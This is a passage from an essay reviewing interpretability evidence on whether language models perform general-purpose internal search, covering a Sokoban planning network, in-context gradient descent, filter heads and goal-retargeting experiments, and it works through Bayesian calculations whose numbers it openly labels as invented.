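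The comparison is loose, however. Haiku got 36 + 59 right, so it resembles a patient who uses an unusual method more than one who has lost an ability. The tasks also differ. Taking 4 from 5 is much easier than adding two-digit numbers, and choosing a verb differs from choosing a rhyme. A proper double dissociation would require giving both models the same two tests.

Even a proper double dissociation might not prove that the systems are separate. The psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner objected in 1988 that a single underlying process can produce one if more of it helps with one task and hurts with the other. In the results on dogs, for example, small Qwen-3 models choose the wrong verb but give the right number even after a wrong verb. The 14B model chooses the right verb, but gives the right number much less often if the researchers force the wrong verb on it. A single change could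 explain this apparent double dissociation between choosing verbs and producing numbers. Larger models may tie the verb and the number together more tightly, which would help them choose the verb but also make them change the number to fit a wrong one.

The contrast between Haiku and Qwen-3 therefore doesn't establish that arithmetic and planning use separate machinery. Even so, Haiku both adds by heuristics and plans, so the fact that a model adds by heuristics doesn't imply that it never plans.

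Studies of circuits give more direct evidence about whether models use different components for different tasks. Nikankin and colleagues found that even different arithmetic operations rely on partly different neurons. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect in four couplets to two attention heads, which contributed little when the model planned an answer to a question. Llama-3.1-8B does use the same neurons for sums and for calculations with months, but those tasks all involve addition. If a model uses partly different components for even two kinds of planning, its method for sums is weak evidence of how it does either.

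### A network that plans its moves

Researchers have mapped planning more fully in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error. The network applies its three layers three times before each move and keeps its internal activity from one move to the next.

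The network stores its plan as a set of maps of the board, which the researchers call path channels. A channel might represent pushes to the right, for example. If a square on that channel is strongly active, the network intends to push a box to the right when it reaches that square. The plan develops in four steps:

1. The network marks possible first moves next to the boxes and possible last moves next to the targets.
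2. It extends these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and removes it.
4. If two paths for the same box remain, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left.

To test whether the path channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps but still let them respond to the current board. This reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. They also strengthened the connections that extend paths, which allowed the network, trained only on 10 × 10 boards, to solve a puzzle on a 40 × 40 board.

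The Sokoban network searches in the ordinary sense, because it builds alternative paths, discards bad ones and chooses among the rest. Researchers know much less about how Leela compares lines of play when it looks ahead in chess. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer, and they compare the activity in its path channels to an estimate of how good each move is.

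It is more debatable whether the network explicitly represents an objective, as Hubinger and colleagues require. Training penalized every move, so the network should prefer short routes, and it usually does. But its path channels don't represent a route's length. The preference is partly a by-product of how the search works, since shorter paths tend to win by connecting to the target sooner. The researchers could exploit this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

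Unlike a language model, the network can reuse its layers before each move and was rewarded in training for solving puzzles. The network shows that ordinary training can produce internal search, but it is weak evidence that training to predict text does.

### Transformers that fit a model to their input

The other well-studied case involves transformers, but the task is much less like planning. Von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences of numbers. In the simplest sequences, a fixed rule turns each item into the next. The rule differs between sequences, so the network has to infer it from the items it has seen.

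Suppose the sequence begins 1, 3, 9, so that each number is three times the last. A learner that doesn't know the multiplier, Φ, can look for the value that minimizes the squared errors:

L(Φ) = ½(3 − Φ × 1)² + ½(9 − Φ × 3)²

Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces the error. The slope of L is 10Φ − 30. Starting from Φ = 0 with a step size of 0.05, the first adjustment gives Φ = 1.5, the second gives 2.25, and later adjustments bring Φ closer to 3. The prediction for the next number rises from 0 to 13.5, then to 20.25, and approaches 27.

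Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one simplified attention layer can carry out such a step within a forward pass, without changing the network's weights. The layer needs each item paired with the one before it. They found that the first layer of trained transformers produces these pairs, since a probe could read the previous item from its output almost perfectly. They report that the later layers then behave like gradient-based optimization on the artificial tasks they studied.

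They call this process a mesa-optimizer, but it optimizes only how well its predictions fit the preceding data. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that such a network minimizes an error but point out that this isn't agentic behaviour. The network doesn't choose actions or pursue anything outside the sequence. A language model that learned to fit patterns in this way would be better at prediction but not necessarily at planning.

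### Many planners or one?

Some of these mechanisms are flexible within their own tasks. Haiku can write towards "green" even when nothing in the poem calls for it, so its mechanism for ending a line can accept a new target word. The Sokoban network can handle new arrangements of boxes and targets. But nobody has shown that either mechanism works on other tasks. The Sokoban network can't take on a different kind of goal, and the experiments on Haiku's rhymes didn't test whether the same features help it plan a program or an argument.

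Hanna and Ameisen found evidence against a single planner in the Qwen-3 models. The 14B model can plan ahead to write "an accountant" but hardly plans its couplets, and the two tasks use different mechanisms. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models acquire "piecemeal planning abilities", learning to plan first where planning is common in the training text and reduces their errors most. Maar and colleagues regard planning as a general mechanism, in the sense that similar circuits appear in many models and tasks, but they also found different components for rhymes and answers.

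Larger models could be different. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary text training does little to encourage planning, because it always supplies the correct earlier words, even when the model would have chosen wrong ones. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output might encourage more planning, since the model must continue from its own mistakes. Any resulting planning could still consist of separate mechanisms for separate tasks. None of these studies found the single mechanism that general-purpose internal search would require.

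## How far the errors should move a judgement: a worked calculation and better tests

Arithmetic errors can be evidence about internal search without settling whether it exists. Bayes' rule can be used to work out how strong that evidence is. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis before anyone sees the errors (the prior) by the probability of seeing such errors if the hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence as how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If the ratio is 1, the observation favours neither hypothesis, however striking it looks.

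### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose someone is considering four hypotheses about a language model:

- A: it has general-purpose internal search and applies it to arithmetic.
- B: it has general-purpose internal search but doesn't apply it to arithmetic.
- C: it searches only on particular tasks other than arithmetic.
- D: it doesn't search internally at all.

The observation is that the model makes systematic errors in long sums. The priors and error probabilities below are made up for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

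| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of systematic errors | Prior × probability | Probability after seeing the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: general search, used for sums | 10% | 0.20 | 0.020 | 2.3% |
| B: general search, not used for sums | 20% | 0.90 | 0.180 | 21.1% |
| C: search on other tasks only | 20% | 0.90 | 0.180 | 21.1% |
| D: no search | 50% | 0.95 | 0.475 | 55.6% |

The four products add up to 0.855, and dividing each product by that total gives the last column. The errors nearly rule out A, but D gains less than six percentage points. The probability of general-purpose search of either kind (A or B) drops from 30% to about 23%.

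The errors do so little for D because B and C make them almost as likely. Under all three hypotheses the model adds by some method other than search, and that method may be unreliable. The likelihood ratio between D and B is only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Between D and A it is 4.75. (The probability of errors under D is less than 1 because a network that never searches could still have an exact adder.)

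### Numbers that favour the inference

Someone who finds the argument from arithmetic convincing would choose different numbers. The table below changes some of the original numbers and keeps the rest.

| Change | General-purpose search after seeing the errors |
|---|---|
| None | 23.4% |
| Errors almost impossible under A (0.01) | 21.7% |
| Errors less likely under B (0.50) | 15.5% |
| Priors of 27% for A and 3% for B | 11.0% |
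| Priors of 27% for A and 3% for B, and errors almost impossible under A | 4.3% |

Making errors almost impossible under A hardly helps the argument. Even if the errors ruled out A completely, general-purpose search would still have a probability of 21.6%, because they would not rule out any of B. The large drop comes from moving prior probability from B to A, which assumes that a model with general-purpose search would almost certainly use it for sums. That is premise 3. The errors don't support it, and there is good reason to doubt it, since searching for a total takes more computation than adding.

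Lowering the probability of errors under B also builds in much the same assumption. It suits someone who thinks a general mechanism would detect and correct the model's repeated mistakes, even if that mechanism didn't do the adding.

The probability of 0.2 for systematic errors under A may also be too low. Leela, the chess network, looks ahead and still makes patterned mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues found that, in a general set of puzzles, sacrifices were involved in 57% of the puzzles where Leela lost a solution it had already found, compared with 26% of the puzzles it solved. If systematic errors had a probability of 0.6 under A, the probability of general-purpose search would fall only from 30% to 27%.

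With the numbers most favourable to the argument, the probability that the model searches on at least one task falls from 50% to 31%, so even these numbers don't show that it never searches. The probability of C rises from 20% to 26%.

### Ten thousand errors from one mechanism

Each wrong answer favours D over B by a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, but 10,000 of them, which would be easy to collect from a single model, might seem to be overwhelming evidence for D. Multiplying the ratio once per error would favour D by a factor of about 220 after 100 errors, and by a factor with 235 digits after 10,000.

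This multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent under each hypothesis. For two errors, the correct rule is

P(both errors | H) = P(first error | H) × P(second error | first error, H)

where H is the hypothesis. Once we know that a model often misses close carries, we should expect it to miss more of them, whether or not it can search when it plays chess. The ratio for each further error of the same kind is therefore close to 1, and the total stays near 1.06.

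The close carry errors looked independent only in the sense that tosses of a biased coin are independent once we know the bias. More errors would give a better estimate of the bias, but a model with search and a model without it could both have an adder with that bias. Even unlimited errors could at most reveal exactly how the model adds, and we would still have to ask how probable that way of adding is under each hypothesis.

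Errors from several models add less evidence than they seem to, because the models have similar architectures and learned from similar text. A failure on another kind of task would be more informative, especially a task where search should help.

### Puzzles with cheap checks

A better test would produce a result that is much more probable under one of B, C and D than under the others. It could use puzzles where checking an answer takes much less computation than finding it, such as factoring small numbers. The model would have to answer without written steps, and the puzzles would need to be new, with only a few candidate answers each.

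If the model solved the puzzles, and its activity showed it evaluating several candidates before settling on one, that would favour B or C over D. Success on many unrelated puzzles, including some with rules new to the model, would favour B over C. If the model succeeded only when a superficial clue revealed the answer, that would favour D. Complete failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might have room for a search that training did not produce.

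Researchers have run this kind of test on small transformers trained to find paths through graphs. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that such networks sometimes learn the task, and that those that do can solve almost any problem of the type they trained on. To find out whether these networks used a correct algorithm or a heuristic, the researchers identified which attention operations mattered for each input and reconstructed the computation from them.

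*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a theoretical result about how far such a network could look using depth-first search, which follows one path until it fails and then backs up to try another. Two layers are enough to do this efficiently if the network writes out each move. Every additional layer doubles the distance the network can check before it moves, so ten more layers would multiply it by about a thousand. The paper remarks that large trained models "appear to perform approximate, heuristic-driven search", but its results don't establish this because they are about an exact procedure.

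Most of the evidence on language models trained on ordinary text is about their answers. Scores on the Game of 24 or on tracing a path through a graph measure how often a model succeeds, but they don't show whether it compared candidates.

### One circuit for many choices

If B is true, a single mechanism should compare candidates in unrelated tasks. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found something like this on a small scale. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a list of items followed by a request such as "find the fruit". At the last token before the answer, certain attention heads in the middle layers attended mainly to the item that fitted the request.

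The researchers then gave the model another list and asked for a vehicle, but replaced these heads' queries (the signals that determine what they attend to) with the ones from the fruit prompt. The model usually chose the fruit in the new list. They had located the heads using only categories of objects, but the same heads also worked for some other requests:

| What the transplanted request asked for | How often the model chose the matching item |
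|---|---|
| A category of object | 86% |
| A person's profession | 84% |
| A landmark's country | 58% |
| A person's nationality | 50% |
| A rhyming word | 4% |

The success rate stayed close to 80% with seven other items in the list, and the method also worked across languages. The method worked poorly when the question came before the list. In that case the model relied more on marking each item as a match or not while reading it.

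Under a broad definition of search, these heads do search, with the criterion given as an input. Anyone who accepts that definition should already doubt D. But the prompt supplies all the candidates, and the heads detect a property rather than compute where each option would lead. The failure on rhymes also suggests that a model would need another mechanism to plan a couplet.

Showing that two tasks use many of the same components isn't enough. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five small models for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, disabling a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task about as much as disabling another task's circuit. With one of the two extraction methods, the difference averaged 0.7 percentage points.

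The circuits Li and Subramani found depended more on the method than on the task. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56 when found with the same method, while circuits for the same task scored 0.23 when found with different methods. So if the circuits for chess and travel plans overlapped, the shared parts might be general-purpose ones that the model uses for nearly everything.

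Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but the neurons varied greatly from one example to the next. A convincing result for B would need to show that shared parts compare options, and that disabling them harms choices across many tasks while leaving simple recall intact. Finding that each task has its own parts for comparing options, and that disabling one set leaves the other tasks unharmed, would favour C.

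Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found a possible shared evaluator in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They trained probes to predict whether a model would end up answering a question correctly. The probes needed less than 1% of the neurons in a layer, and the most important neurons overlapped across mathematics and science questions. In one version of Qwen-2.5-7B, they switched off the top 1% of these neurons, one layer at a time. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 75% to an average of 20% across the four layers they tried, but switching off random neurons had almost no effect.

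Switching off these neurons in layer 2 also hurt performance on two other reasoning tests but had little effect on two tests of factual recall. That is roughly the pattern B would produce. However, the researchers call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the neurons they picked may simply be ones with unusually large activity. Also, estimating whether the current attempt will succeed is only part of a search, which would have to compare several options.

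### Changing what counts as a good answer

Another test is to change the criterion inside the network and see whether its choices change to match. The forum post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* calls this retargeting the search and proposes it as a way to make AI systems safe. According to *looking for goal representations in an rl agent update post*, this would require at least finding the parts of the network that determine the search's target and changing their content.

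B would gain strong support if one such change always shifted a model's choices toward the new criterion, whether in games, travel plans or essays. If every task needed its own change, C or D would be more likely. The experiment with lists of fruit and vehicles is a small version of this test, limited to picking items from a list.

Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) tried a related intervention in *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*. Their models played 144 two-player games with two actions per player. The researchers estimated a direction in the network's activity that tracks how strongly the payoffs favour an action, then pushed the activity further along it without changing the prompt.

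They tried this in nine games where one action is best whatever the other player does. The push strengthened the preference for that action in all nine games, in both versions of Qwen2.5 they tested. It had no reliable effect in coordination games, or in games like matching pennies, where one player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Llama 3.1 responded inconsistently, and even a push in a random direction changed its preferences.

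If a criterion governed every choice, the push should have had broader effects, but its limited effects are only weak evidence against such a criterion. In the games where the Qwen models didn't respond, a player's own payoffs don't determine which action is best, so it is less clear what the push should have done. The researchers also strengthened an existing incentive instead of substituting a different one, and even a consistent effect would have covered only one kind of task.

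The same study illustrates how little behaviour can reveal about mechanism. The versions of Qwen2.5 before and after instruction training made the same choice 96.4% of the time, and probes could read the payoff incentive about equally well in both. But once the researchers had accounted for the payoffs themselves, this internal signal helped predict the choice only in the instruction-trained version.

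The blog post *Searching for Goals* describes a more direct attempt at retargeting in a small transformer agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. Probes could predict the agent's likely goals, such as gathering coal, but probes given only the game screen's contents did just as well. Steering the agent along the probes' directions didn't make it pursue other goals.

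Changing the weights worked better. The investigators trained copies of the agent on single goals, such as killing cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the agent's 5 million weights was enough to match the retrained copy's performance on the new goal. But the important weights seemed specific to each goal, with no common set that could be aimed at any goal. The post concludes that the agent has reflexes for its goals and no retargetable long-term reasoning. A similar result in a language model would count against B, but one small game-playing agent is weak evidence about language models.

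### Networks known to search

A negative result is informative only if the test would probably have detected search in a network that had it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a test detects general-purpose search in 90% of the networks that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. A negative result would then reduce the probability of general-purpose search from 23% to about 3%. If the test detected only 20% of real cases, the same result would reduce the probability only to 20%.

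Researchers can estimate the detection rate using positive controls, which are networks already known to search. The Sokoban network is the best candidate because researchers can follow how it chooses between plans. In one puzzle with two equally good routes, the slightly stronger plan normally suppressed the other, but both stayed active when Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between them. A similar result in a language model would be much better evidence that the model compares options than a probe that can read two of them.

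Work on this network has already exposed a weakness in probes, a common tool. Taufeeque and colleagues altered the network's activity to make it take a different move. For the player's own movements, they succeeded only 21% of the time when they used directions from earlier probes, compared with 53% when they changed the channels that store those movements. For box movements, the difference was much smaller (83% and 86%). The probes had partly relied on activity that was correlated with the plan but didn't cause the moves. Someone who had tried only the probes for the player's movements might have concluded that the plan had little effect on what the network did.

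Sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break activity down into recognisable features, did better. Researchers often use them on language models. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that they found features for the network's actions, though these were somewhat less accurate than individual channels. This was an easy control, however, because many of this network's channels already have a clear meaning, unlike most neurons in a language model.

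Leela is a second positive control, at least for look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues suggest that another chess network of similar design and strength may also have learned look-ahead or search. The small transformers trained on graphs could be a third control. The tools also need negative controls, meaning networks that don't search, because a test that counts any overlap between two tasks as a shared search circuit would find one almost everywhere.

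The forum post *Searching for Searching for Search* argues that looking for search in networks raises such serious conceptual problems that it may not be worth pursuing. Controls partly avoid these problems, because people who can't agree on a definition of search may still agree that a particular network searches. Some problems would remain, since it is debatable whether even the Sokoban network represents an objective in the way that Hubinger and colleagues require.

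None of these controls is a language model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes 35 models built to provide a reliable reference for interpretability tools on natural language. Only a fixed number of neurons are active in each pass, so researchers know exactly which ones contribute to the output. These models can show whether a tool finds the right neurons, but they were not built to search. A closer control would be a language model trained to search within a single pass on some tasks and to write ordinary text otherwise. Nobody seems to have built one and tried the usual tools on it, so we have no good estimate of how often those tools would miss a search in a model like Claude or Qwen.
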